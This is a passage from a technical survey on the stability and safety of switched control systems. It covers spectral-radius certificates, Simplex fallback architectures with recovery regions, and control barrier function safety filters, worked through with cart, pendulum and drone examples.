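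For the same pair of modes, two nodes are enough. The proof uses V₁ = a² + 0.01b² when mode 1 comes next and V₂ = 0.01a² + b² when mode 2 does. With c = 0.99, mode 1 takes the state to 0.99(a, a), where both functions are about 0.99a². This is at least 1 percent less than V₁ was before the step. The same argument works for mode 2, so the pair is stable. The next mode doesn't have to be known while the machine runs, because the functions are used only in the proof.

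The table shows the largest factor by which some of these methods can overestimate ρ. For polynomials of degree 2d, this factor is N^(1/(2d)), where N is the number of monomials of degree d in the n state variables. The method in the last row uses one quadratic function that must decrease over every block of k steps, and its factor is n^(1/(2k)). This method is equivalent to using a path-complete graph with a loop for every sequence of k modes.

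| Method | 2 state variables | 10 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 1.32 | 2.72 |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 1.20 | 2.14 |
| Quadratic function over blocks of 5 steps | 1.07 | 1.26 |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and the example shows that the actual result can be much better. Better guarantees require a lot of computation. With 10 state variables, degree 10 requires matrices with 2,002 rows, and six modes give 7,776 blocks of five steps.

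Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, try to keep the graph small. Their algorithm starts with a small path-complete graph and computes the best upper bound on ρ that can be proved with it. It then looks for the tight arrows, whose conditions leave no slack. If two or more tight arrows leave a node, the algorithm can split that node into copies, one for each node that its arrows lead to. This gives the next calculation more freedom.

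If at most one tight arrow leaves each node, the bound is exact, because the tight arrows then form separate loops and one of these loops is a periodic signal that grows at the rate the bound gives. The test can therefore never succeed for a set of matrices that violates the finiteness conjecture. Ninite and Jungers do not prove that the algorithm always stops or that its bounds converge to ρ.

They tested it on 500 random systems with six modes and two state variables. They compared it with *De Bruijn graphs*, whose nodes correspond to all sequences of modes of a fixed length. The bounds from De Bruijn graphs converge to ρ as the length grows, but the number of nodes grows exponentially. The new graphs were smaller in 46 of the 500 cases and never larger. In one case, a graph with 36 nodes gave the same result as a De Bruijn graph with 7,776. The largest difference in computing time was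 10.5 seconds versus 2,165 seconds.

### Certificates from measurements

All these methods need the matrices. If the modes are unknown, one can still estimate ρ from recorded steps, each consisting of a state and the state that followed. Joris Kenanian and colleagues introduced a method that does not require knowing which mode was active. It uses a quadratic function to measure the size of the state, and chooses that function to minimize γ, the largest factor by which the size grew in any recorded step.

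This function might still grow faster from states that are not in the data. If the starting states are random and independent, statistics can bound the share of directions in which this happens, at a chosen level of confidence. That bound also limits how much faster the function can grow in these bad directions, because the modes are linear and any bad direction lies close to good ones. If at most 1 percent of directions are bad for each mode and the function is the ordinary squared length, the true ρ can exceed γ by about 0.01 percent with two state variables and by 9 percent with five.

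The method also requires a known minimum probability for every mode, because a dangerous mode that is rarely active might not appear in the data. A confidence level of 95 percent means that at most 5 percent of data sets would give a bound below the true ρ.

*Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) compared this direct method with an indirect one. The indirect method uses half the data to estimate the matrices and the other half to check how often the estimated model predicts badly. It then computes a bound on ρ for the model and enlarges that bound to allow for the model's errors. The test system had five state variables and switched among three unknown communication networks. With little measurement noise, the indirect method needed about 800 recorded steps to certify stability with 95 percent confidence, and the direct method needed about 2,200.

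The difference was greater when about one measurement in 250 had an error as large as the state itself. The direct method then failed to certify stability, because its function must satisfy the condition at every recorded step, including the corrupted ones. The indirect method still succeeded because it discarded the steps that fitted its model worst. Vuille and colleagues suggest that a more robust version of the direct method might fix this.

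Both methods assume linear modes. *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (2025) extends the definition to some nonlinear modes, with applications to neural networks. Its results apply to modes that preserve order, meaning that raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Most feedback controllers violate this condition because they push back against a displacement. Under the soft controller, for example, moving the cart further to the right lowers its velocity at the next step.

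## From 1995: fallback controllers and their recovery regions

The stability certificates described so far require either a model of each mode or recorded data that represent it well. A learned controller, or one written by another company, may come with neither. Engineers can still keep a machine within its limits by pairing such a controller with a verified fallback in a Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and their colleagues developed this architecture in the 1990s for a problem unrelated to machine learning.

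### Upgrading software in a running plant

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories where people were afraid to change the software. In one anecdote, a research department improved a production process and demonstrated the result in a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the technician who had programmed the controllers had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process.

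Critical systems often run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, which all the copies share. It also makes upgrades difficult. If one computer out of three gets new software, the other two outvote it, however good the software is. If two get it and it has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

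Their way out was to let the controllers disagree and to judge them by what happens to the plant. They distinguished the operational states, in which the plant does its work, from mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and called everything in between hazardous. A new controller may issue any commands it likes as long as the plant stays safe. The software for each part of a plant has three components:

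- The application unit contains the new controller, which nobody has to trust.
- The safety unit contains a simple, trusted controller, and all of the application unit's communication with the outside passes through it.
- The management unit carries out upgrades and handles software faults.

In later versions, these became the task policy, the fallback controller and the decision module. During an upgrade, the new controller first receives measurements and calculates commands that the system monitors but doesn't use. Once its output has settled, the new controller replaces the old one.

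Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it was running, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the architecture to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

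Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The second, untrusted algorithm is now often a neural network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

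### Why the state never leaves the region

The *recovery region* consists of the states from which the fallback is proved to restore safety without breaking a limit. The simplest kind is a sublevel set {V ≤ c} of the fallback's Lyapunov function. It has to meet two conditions:

- Every state in the set respects the machine's limits, and the fallback never asks for more force there than the motor can deliver.
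- From every state in the set, one control period under the fallback lowers V (except at the equilibrium, where V stays at zero).

At each tick, the task policy proposes a command, and the decision module uses a model of the plant to predict the state at the next tick. If V is at most c at the predicted state, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

Suppose the state is in the set at tick k. If the module accepts the policy's command, the next state is in the set because the module has checked that it will be. If the fallback acts, V falls from a value that was at most c, so the next state is in the set too. A machine that starts in the set therefore stays there at every tick.

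The proof does not depend on how the policy works. The policy may be random, badly trained or under an attacker's control, and it may propose a different kind of bad action at every tick. The proof also does not depend on how often control switches between the policy and the fallback controller, so it needs no dwell time.

But the proof only shows that the set is invariant. The state need not return to the equilibrium and can cycle inside the set indefinitely, as a later section explains.

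The state also has to stay within the limits between ticks, when the module doesn't check it. The prediction should therefore cover the whole control period, or the set should lie some distance inside the limits.

### Finding the largest ellipse

A larger recovery region gives the task policy more room to work. With a quadratic function V = x'Px, the region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two state variables. On the set {V ≤ c}, the largest value of |h'x| is

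√(c h'P⁻¹h).

If the machine must satisfy |h'x| ≤ b, then c can be at most b²/(h'P⁻¹h). A limit on the motor has the same form, because a linear fallback u = Kx is also a weighted sum of the state variables. The largest c that satisfies every limit is the smallest of these bounds.

Take the cart with the fallback u = −q − 2v, which imitates a spring of stiffness 1 and a damper of strength 2. The Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity matrix gives

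P = [1.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] and P⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 3],

so V = 1.5q² + qv + 0.5v², and V falls at the rate q² + v². The end stops require |q| ≤ 1. For h = (1, 0), h'P⁻¹h is 1, which allows c = 1. Suppose that the motor can push with at most 1.5 newtons. For the fallback's command, h is (−1, −2) and h'P⁻¹h is 9, so c can be at most 2.25/9 = 0.25. The motor therefore determines the size of the region. With c = 0.25, the cart stays within half a meter of the mark, although the rail extends a full meter.

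A different P can do better. Write the ellipse as x'W⁻¹x ≤ 1, where W is an unknown positive definite matrix. Its area, or its volume in higher dimensions, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of W. The conditions become

- AW + WA' < 0, which makes the function fall under the fallback
- h'Wh ≤ b² for each limit on the state
- KWK' ≤ m² for a motor limit of m.

All of them are linear in W, and the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function, so a computer can find the largest ellipse by convex optimization. If the engineer hasn't chosen K yet, the product KW can be another unknown, and the problem is still convex.

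For the cart, the best choice is W = [1 −0.5; −0.5 0.8125]. The resulting ellipse touches both the end stops and the motor limit and has more than twice the area of the first one.

Adhikary and Dey (2026) object in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing ways of designing fallbacks neither set a deadline for recovery nor aim for a large recovery region. A shorter deadline can mean a smaller region. In the largest ellipse for the cart, the fallback is guaranteed to halve its Lyapunov function within 0.76 seconds. Shortening this to 0.46 seconds, by adding the condition AW + WA' + 1.5W ≤ 0, reduces the area of the largest possible ellipse by a third.

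### The decision module at work

Suppose the module uses the first ellipse, with c = 0.25, and measures every 20 milliseconds. The cart is at q = 0.3 and moves outward at v = 0.2, so V is 0.215. The task policy pushes outward with the full 1.5 newtons.

| Tick | V now | V predicted under the policy | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.235 | task policy |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.258 | fallback |
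| 3 | 0.232 | depends on the return condition | fallback |

At the second tick, the policy's command would take the cart out of the ellipse, so the fallback acts and V falls.

A module that checked only the current state would have allowed the second command, and V would have been too high by the next measurement. In the worst case, V could reach about 0.28. The fallback might then need 1.6 newtons, more than the motor can deliver, and the proof would no longer apply.

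In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) accepted a risk of this kind. They built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm balances a pole. The task policy was a small neural network, and the recovery region was an estimate of the largest ellipsoid in the four-dimensional state space from which the fallback could recover. They point out that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a conservative estimate. They report that this problem never occurred in their experiments.

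Lowering the threshold can replace the prediction. In the cart's ellipse, no command of up to 1.5 newtons can raise V faster than 1.58 per second, or by more than 0.032 in one period. A module can therefore switch to the fallback as soon as V exceeds 0.218, without checking the policy's command. It interrupts the policy more often, because the lower threshold allows for the worst command every time.

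### Errors in the model

Both parts of the proof use a model of the plant, one to predict the effect of the policy's command and the other to show that the fallback lowers V. If a load brings the cart's mass to 2 kilograms, the fallback is still stable, but the ellipse is no longer invariant. At q = 0.25 and v = 0.36, just inside the boundary, V rises under the fallback. The proof for the fallback still holds if the total mass stays below about 1.48 kilograms, because V then falls at every state.

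Damage can change a machine in the same way. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may stop working after a physical failure, because the fallback was designed for the undamaged plant. The decision module would keep accepting commands based on a recovery region that is no longer valid.

Small errors are easier to handle. Under the fallback, the cart stays in the ellipse despite any outside push of up to about 0.28 newtons, because V falls fast enough at the boundary to offset the push. The module also needs a margin for errors in its prediction. Since √V measures the size of the state, an error e in the predicted state can change √V by at most √V(e). If r is a known upper bound on √V(e), the module can accept the policy's command only when √V at the predicted state is at most √c − r.

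Nesti and colleagues checked their ellipsoid by simulating the fallback from a grid of states on its boundary. They varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and found no state from which the fallback failed. They acknowledge that the test gives no absolute guarantee because it covers only a sample of the states.

### When to return control

The proof establishes when the fallback must take over, but not how long it must stay in control. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the fallback in the traditional design stays in control forever. This makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, which an engineer has to repair anyway, but it is wasteful for a learned policy that made one poor decision or would have worked well without a disturbance, such as someone bumping into the robot.

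If the module returned control as soon as it predicted that the policy's next command was safe, the state would remain in the region, but a policy that keeps pushing the state outward could make the controllers alternate at almost every tick. A *return condition* prevents this. It affects how often the controllers switch and how much of the time the policy is in control, while the takeover test keeps the state in the region.

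*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that returns control to the policy only after the fallback has been active for a fixed time, and only if the predicted next state is in the recovery region. The fixed wait comes from dwell-time theory, but that theory can't show that the switched system converges, because nobody knows how fast an unverified policy can destabilize the machine. The wait also doesn't depend on the state. The fallback therefore stays on after a quick recovery, and if something disturbs the machine during the wait, the time may run out while the state is still close to the boundary.

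The alternative is to wait until V has fallen to a lower level αc, with α between 0 and 1. This is hysteresis with the thresholds c and αc. For the cart's first ellipse, the eigenvalues of P are 0.293 and 1.707, so V is between 0.293 and 1.707 times q² + v². As V falls at the rate q² + v², its relative rate of decrease is between 1/1.707 = 0.586 and 1/0.293 = 3.41 per second. With α = 0.5, recovery from the boundary takes between

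ln(2)/3.41 = 0.20 seconds and ln(2)/0.586 = 1.18 seconds.

The lower bound rules out Zeno behavior, since infinitely many recoveries of at least 0.20 seconds each cannot fit into a finite time. The upper bound limits how long the task may have to wait. Solving the equations of motion shows that the slowest recovery actually takes 1.01 seconds. In the example above, the fallback keeps control for about 0.9 seconds.

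Because the module predicts one tick ahead, the fallback can take over slightly before V reaches c. With ticks of 20 milliseconds, V is at least 0.218 at that moment, so the recovery still takes at least 0.16 seconds. The gap between the two levels should be too wide for the policy to cross in a single period. With α = 0.5, any period shorter than 0.079 seconds meets this condition. If the period is much longer, the policy might propose an unacceptable command as soon as it regains control.

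Nesti and colleagues chose α = 0.1 by trial for their pendulum. For the cart, the same value would lengthen the recovery to between 0.67 and 3.9 seconds. The policy would then start closer to the equilibrium and usually run longer before the next interruption.

A module can also check how long the policy will be able to run. Some designs do this with a *barrier certificate*. Yang, Islam and colleagues use one to identify the recovery region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is positive at every forbidden state and cannot rise above zero under the fallback if it starts at or below zero. The set {B ≤ 0} is then invariant under the fallback. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B doesn't have to fall everywhere, so the set can have a less regular shape. Under a *reverse switching* condition, the module returns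 control to the policy only if the state will then stay in this set for some minimum time.

The prediction can assume the worst possible commands or simulate the actual policy. If it assumes the worst, the module can return control to the cart's policy for a guaranteed 0.05 seconds once V is below 0.171. The guarantee cannot be much longer, because a policy pushing with full force can take the cart from rest at the mark to the edge of the ellipse in 0.39 seconds. Simulating the policy allows longer guarantees, but the module needs a copy of the network and has to predict its inputs. This is feasible if the inputs are only position and velocity, and much harder if they include camera images. A wrong prediction causes an extra switch but does not endanger the machine as long as the takeover test remains in place.

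### Larger regions from reachability analysis

An ellipse can cover only a small part of the states from which the fallback can recover. At q = 0.2 and v = 1, the cart is far outside the first ellipse, with V at 0.76. The fallback commands a force of −2.2 newtons, and the motor delivers −1.5. Even so, the cart turns around at q = 0.56, well before the end stop.

One can calculate the full recovery region for this simple machine. When the cart moves to the right at a speed above about 0.26 m/s, the motor brakes at full force, and the cart avoids the end stop if q + v²/3 is at most 0.997. The region is symmetric and has a total area of 6.5 m²/s, compared with 1.1 for the first ellipse and 2.4 for the largest ellipse. The task policy could therefore operate in a region almost six times as large as the first ellipse.

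*Reachability analysis* finds such regions when the equations are too complicated to solve by hand. The computer starts with a small cell of states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine can reach from there under the fallback, taking the motor limit into account. If this set stays within the machine's limits and eventually lies entirely inside an ellipse known to be invariant, the cell belongs to the recovery region.

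In 2014 Stanley Bak and colleagues combined the two methods in a Simplex design that does part of this calculation while the machine runs. If the policy's command leads to a state in the ellipse, a quick check of V is enough. Otherwise, the module calculates where the fallback would take the machine from the predicted states, and accepts the command if every possible path returns to the ellipse without breaking a limit.

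The invariance proof changes slightly. Whenever the policy acts, the module has already proved that the fallback can recover from the next state. If the module rejects the following command, or cannot finish checking it, the fallback follows the recovery that the module proved one tick earlier. V may exceed c during this recovery, but the state stays within the machine's limits.

Gaining this space takes computing time. The calculated sets have to contain all possible states, so every approximation makes them larger. For example, if the computer uses boxes aligned with the axes, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide. If each step turns and encloses the previous box, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight steps, although the square has not grown. This *wrapping effect* can make a safe recovery look unsafe. Taylor models reduce it by describing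 the set with a polynomial and a small error interval, but they take longer to calculate. If the result isn't ready within one control period during operation, the fallback must take over, even if the command was safe.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do the heavy computation in advance. Their robot follows a path and must stay within a meter of it. The state is the robot's distance from the path and its heading error, and the path's curvature is a parameter. They first find one ellipse in which the fallback converges at every curvature in a chosen range. They then divide the range into narrow intervals and the state space into cells. For each interval, they test whether the fallback brings each cell safely into the ellipse, and they split any cell that fails the test into smaller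 cells, up to a fixed depth.

The result is a stored region for each interval of curvature. During driving, the module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and lets the policy act only if the predicted state is in the regions for all of them. This check is fast, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and four need 100 million. The method also cannot cover conditions that the engineer left out of the advance calculation.

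Jäger and colleagues say that a state in all the relevant regions is safe even if the curvature changes from one interval to another during the recovery. This needs a further argument, because a change in curvature is a switch between modes. The earlier two-step example, with gains K₁ and K₂, shows the problem if neither coordinate may exceed 10. From (0, 1), each mode alone reaches zero without breaking the limit, so the state is in both recovery regions. But alternating between the modes, starting with K₁, triples the state at every step and breaks the limit at the third step. Ruling this out requires calculating the region with the curvature free to vary within the whole relevant range, which makes the region smaller.

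Once the state is well inside the ellipse, with V at most αc, their module returns control to the policy. Jäger and colleagues justify this by saying that V is a common Lyapunov function there, so the system is stable under arbitrary switching. V falls at every curvature while the fallback is active, but it need not fall under the task policy. The takeover test still keeps the machine safe, and the gap between the levels limits the switching.

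Their module can also choose among several fallbacks, such as a slow one and a fast one. A command is acceptable if at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state, so the policy can use the union of their recovery regions. During a recovery, the module may switch to another fallback only if it has a shorter guaranteed recovery time and its region contains the predicted state. Since there are finitely many fallbacks, the switching must stop.

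*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) goes further and drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Its design does the verification while the machine runs. The fallback can then be a controller too complex to analyze as a whole, because the module has to prove only one recovery safe at a time. Jäger and colleagues describe such designs as checking whole sequences of commands and using a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. The first safe sequence has to be available before the policy gets control. Otherwise, the module would have nothing safe to do if its first check failed.

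## 2014 to 2025: staying within limits without settling

A recovery region guarantees that a machine never breaks a limit, and stability guarantees that it returns to its equilibrium. Neither property implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because the same Lyapunov function can prove both.

### Two separate properties

A stable mode can violate a limit on the state before it settles. Suppose x₂ must stay between −2 and 2 in Branicky's mode 1, [−1 10; −100 −1], which is stable. From (1, 0), the state spirals into the equilibrium, but x₂ first swings to about −3, within 0.05 seconds.

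The cart from the previous section, with its first recovery ellipse, is an example of the opposite case. The fallback takes over when V reaches 0.25 and returns control when V falls to 0.125. If the task policy always pushes right with 1.5 newtons and the decision module checks V continuously, the policy moves the cart from rest at the mark to the edge of the ellipse. The fallback then needs 0.93 seconds to halve V, and the policy starts pushing again.

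After a few rounds of switching, the motion repeats every 1.16 seconds, with the policy in control for 0.21 seconds and the fallback for 0.95. The cart moves back and forth between 32 and 36 centimeters from the mark. It stays far from the end stop at one meter but never returns to the mark, although the fallback alone would take it there.

This can happen even with a sound policy. The policy might be steering the cart toward a package 90 centimeters from the mark, which is a safe place to stop but lies outside the ellipse. The cart would cycle in the same way and never reach the package.

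### Controllers that aim at different points

A task policy and its fallback often aim at different points. A delivery drone's policy steers it toward the customer, while its fallback might make it hover at a fixed point. Most of the theorems described so far assume that all modes have the same equilibrium. Without a shared equilibrium, a machine at rest in one mode starts moving when the other takes over, so it can't settle while the switching continues. One can still try to prove that it stays in a bounded region.

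Piccini, August and colleagues (2023), in *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems*, show that a system's state stays within limits, even if it never settles, by finding an *absorbing set*. Under every switching signal, a state that starts in this set stays there, and a state that starts outside enters it within a time limit that depends only on how far away it starts. For a function V of the state, the set {V ≤ γ} is absorbing if there is a constant ρ > 0 such that, wherever V exceeds γ, V falls at a rate of at least ρ in every mode. A state that starts with V = V₀ > γ then enters the set within (V₀ − γ)/ρ seconds and can't leave.

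A computer can search for V if the modes are polynomial. It first looks for a polynomial V that decreases in every mode outside a chosen ball, using sums of squares as certificates. It then looks for the smallest γ for which {V ≤ γ} contains the ball.

One of their examples has three modes of the form x' = Ax + b, with A = [−1 −1; 1 −1] and b equal to (1, 1), (−1, 1) or (1, −1). The equilibria are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), respectively, and the trajectories of each mode spiral into its equilibrium. The search found a polynomial of degree 4 with γ = 38.43, which gives a nearly circular set with a radius between 1.41 and 1.47. An earlier analysis of the same system required a lower limit on the average dwell time, but this one covers all switching signals.

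The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −2‖x‖² + 2b'x. Since every b has length √2, this rate is negative whenever ‖x‖ exceeds √2, so any disk centered at the origin with a radius greater than √2 is absorbing. Under some switching signals, the state never converges to a point. For example, if the system alternates between the second and third modes every 3.14 seconds, the state eventually moves back and forth between (−1.09, 0) and (1.09, 0).

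Suppose the fallback drives the cart to the mark and the policy drives it to a point 0.4 meters to the right, both with stiffness 1 and damping 2. Centering the function V from the previous section halfway between the two targets gives an absorbing set in which q stays between −0.17 and 0.57. A cart that starts in this set therefore never reaches an end stop, however often the controllers switch. These bounds are wider than necessary, since the cart ends up between 0 and 0.4.

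The method also works when one mode never settles by itself. Piccini and colleagues found an absorbing set for a system that switches between a stable mode and a Van der Pol oscillator, whose state ends up circling its only equilibrium, which is unstable. When the modes are linear and share an equilibrium, an absorbing set implies full stability. Any motion of a linear system can be scaled down, so if the state always enters some bounded set, it must also enter every smaller copy of that set.

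Like the earlier certificates, this one requires a model of each mode. It protects the machine only if the absorbing set lies inside the machine's limits.

### Filters that correct each command

Instead of replacing an unsafe command with the fallback's, a *safety filter* changes it as little as possible. In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada published a widely used way to do this, based on a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is positive at safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set, and for which some command always satisfies

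h' ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets the machine approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets, so h never falls below zero. At every instant the filter picks the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the condition. For most machines this is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose that the cart may approach the left end stop no faster than 2 meters per second for each meter that remains. Then h = 2(q + 1) + v, and with α = 2 the condition becomes

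u ≥ −4(q + 1) − 4v.

At q = −0.5 and v = −0.8, the force must be at least 1.2 newtons to the right. If the policy outputs 1.3 newtons to the right, the filter leaves it unchanged, but if it outputs 1.5 newtons to the left, the filter applies 1.2 newtons to the right instead.

If the proposal comes from the soft controller, the filtered cart is a switched system with two modes. The motor acts either like the soft spring and damper around the mark, or like a spring of stiffness 4 and a damper of strength 4 around the end stop. It always applies the larger of the two forces, so the forces are equal when it switches. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives this two-mode form for any linear plant with a linear controller and one linear limit. Such a filter is therefore a form of switching in which the control does not jump. The three-dimensional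 example of Carmona and colleagues showed that two modes can still be unstable together even when they agree at the boundary.

### Unwanted equilibria

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that a barrier condition can create new resting points. They studied a controller that sets the velocity of a robot in the plane. The robot must reach the origin while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 centered at (0, 3). At each moment, a quadratic program chooses a small velocity that obeys the barrier condition and, as far as possible, lowers V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂².

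Because V puts more weight on x₁, the robot first moves sideways until it is above the obstacle, then straight down toward the goal. It stops at the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5). Near this point, V along the obstacle is about 10.1 + 1.5x₁², so moving left or right would raise V, and the robot returns after a small sideways push. Even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, fails to reach the goal. If the coefficient of x₁² in V were below 1.5 instead of 3, V would decrease on either side and the robot would slide off.

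Reis and colleagues proposed a controller that rotates V near the obstacle, so that the direction in which V falls fastest never points straight into the obstacle. For plants with an independent command for each state variable, they proved that this leaves no equilibria on the obstacle's boundary. In the simulations, all motions then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) gives a simpler change to the program, which removes all unwanted equilibria inside the safe set but only one type on the boundary.

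A safety filter can create unwanted equilibria even when the controller it surrounds already brings every state to the goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* and showed that these equilibria appear only on the boundary of the safe set. They occur where the filter exactly cancels the controller's push toward the forbidden region. Changing α does not move or remove them.

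The safe set doesn't need an obstacle in it. In one example the robot must stay in a disk of radius √10 around (0, 2), and its controller commands the velocity

u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂).

Both eigenvalues of this loop are −1, so without the filter the robot reaches the origin from anywhere. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disk, the command is (9, 3), which points straight out of the disk. The controller would move the robot farther away before bringing it back, and this same growth before decay makes switching dangerous. The filter blocks the outward motion, so the robot stops. Mestres and colleagues found that (3, 3) is a stable equilibrium, so nearby states end there too.

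If the safe set is a sublevel set of the controller's own Lyapunov function, the controller never drives the state out of it, so the filter never acts and the system reaches the goal from every safe state. No such function is available for an unverified policy.

When there is an obstacle in the plane, no controller whose command varies continuously with the state can bring every starting state safely to the goal. From some states the robot passes the obstacle on the left, and from others on the right. If the filtered system has no limit cycles (closed paths that the state follows forever), it must have at least one unwanted equilibrium. At best, there is exactly one and it is unstable, so only a curve of starting states leads to it.

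Choosing a better controller can sometimes achieve this best case. The 2026 paper *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* describes training a controller together with its filter in an example with a circular obstacle. Before training, the filtered system had a stable unwanted equilibrium. After training, all the simulated motions reached the goal, and their pattern suggested that one unstable equilibrium remained. But Mestres and colleagues constructed a plant and a safe set for which every stabilizing linear controller leaves a stable unwanted equilibrium at the same point.

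### Cycles and unbounded motion

A filtered system can also keep moving forever. In a three-dimensional example by Mestres and colleagues, the goal is the origin and the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 around (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, x₁ shrinks at rate 1, while the other two coordinates shrink at rate 6 and rotate. With the filter, a state that starts on a certain circle of radius 0.92 on the far side of the ball goes around that circle forever, once every 6.3 seconds. States on the ball slightly inside the circle move to (3, 0, 0) and stay there, while states slightly outside it move around the ball and reach the goal. In the plane, however, a large enough α rules out limit cycles in the safe set if the forbidden region has finitely many pieces.

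Some limits force the state to go to infinity. Suppose the cart runs on an endless rail and must obey v ≥ 0.5(q − 2). Starting at q = 3, it must move right at 0.5 meters per second or more, and the farther it goes, the faster it must move. Its distance beyond q = 2 grows at least as fast as e^(0.5t), whatever the controller does. This limit is unusual for a cart, but Mestres and colleagues proved that every linear plant with fewer commands than state variables has some limit with this effect. In a plant with many state variables, such a limit may look harmless.

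A state can also escape even if a different controller could have prevented it. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to a spring of stiffness 1 with a weak damper of strength 0.2. If α is below about 0.296, the states that return to the equilibrium fill the inside of a closed curve. From just outside the curve, the swings grow until the state escapes to infinity, even though it obeys the rule throughout. At higher values of α, the closed curve disappears, but some states still escape.

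Engineers can avoid this for simple limits. Kiss and colleagues proved that for linear plants with two state variables and one linear limit, the filtered system is stable from every starting state if both modes are stable. This covers the cart's end-stop rule above. The result fails in higher dimensions. Kiss and colleagues cite a four-variable example in which both modes are stable but the filtered system still oscillates. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames therefore also require a common quadratic Lyapunov function for the two modes.

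### Measured chattering

In theory, the barrier condition produces a continuous command, but a digital filter can still chatter near the boundary. Jäger and colleagues warn that this chatter wears out the motors.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured this chattering in predictive filters, a related type that has no barrier function. At each step, a predictive filter plans a series of commands that would bring the machine to a known safe set, and applies the first one. The standard version keeps only this first command close to the policy's, so it lets the policy drive the machine up to the limit, corrects it sharply, and lets it approach again.

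Their version minimizes the corrections over several future steps, predicting them by simulating the policy on the plant model. They tested it on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone whose controller was set to fly it 1.5 meters to each side, although the filter allowed only 0.75. The table shows averages over five flights of 497 steps each. The second column shows how much the commands changed from step to step over the flight.

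| Filter | Change in commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | none | none |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Two steps | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |
| One step, with a penalty on changing the command | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |

Near the limit, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimeters with the one-step filter and by 3.6 centimeters with the ten-step filter. Because the ten-step filter starts correcting earlier, it overrode the controller in 39 percent of steps, compared with 15 percent for the one-step filter. In simulation, it also took about 60 percent longer to compute. It has to simulate a copy of the policy, so it can't be used in this form with a human pilot.

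The drone used a conventional linear controller. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, which included two policies trained by reinforcement learning, having the filter look further ahead reduced the changes in the commands by up to 73 percent. The one-step filter chattered in these simulations even though its model of the plant was very accurate, so a better model would not have solved the problem.

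Chattering can also undermine the safety proof. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that the proof relies on a bound on the model's errors, which engineers estimate from test runs. If those runs contained no rapid changes in the command, the errors during chattering may exceed the bound.

### When staying within limits is enough

Arguably, safety often doesn't require convergence. The drone in this experiment had no equilibrium to reach, since its task was to fly back and forth. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle harms nobody, and for many machines bounded motion within the limits is enough for the safety case.

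The reply fails if cycling wears the machine out. The cart that moves between 32 and 36 centimeters from the mark reverses its motor force twice every 1.16 seconds, or about 150,000 times a day. A gearbox that fails after a million reversals would last about a week. Once the gearbox breaks, the fallback can no longer deliver the forces that the proof depends on.

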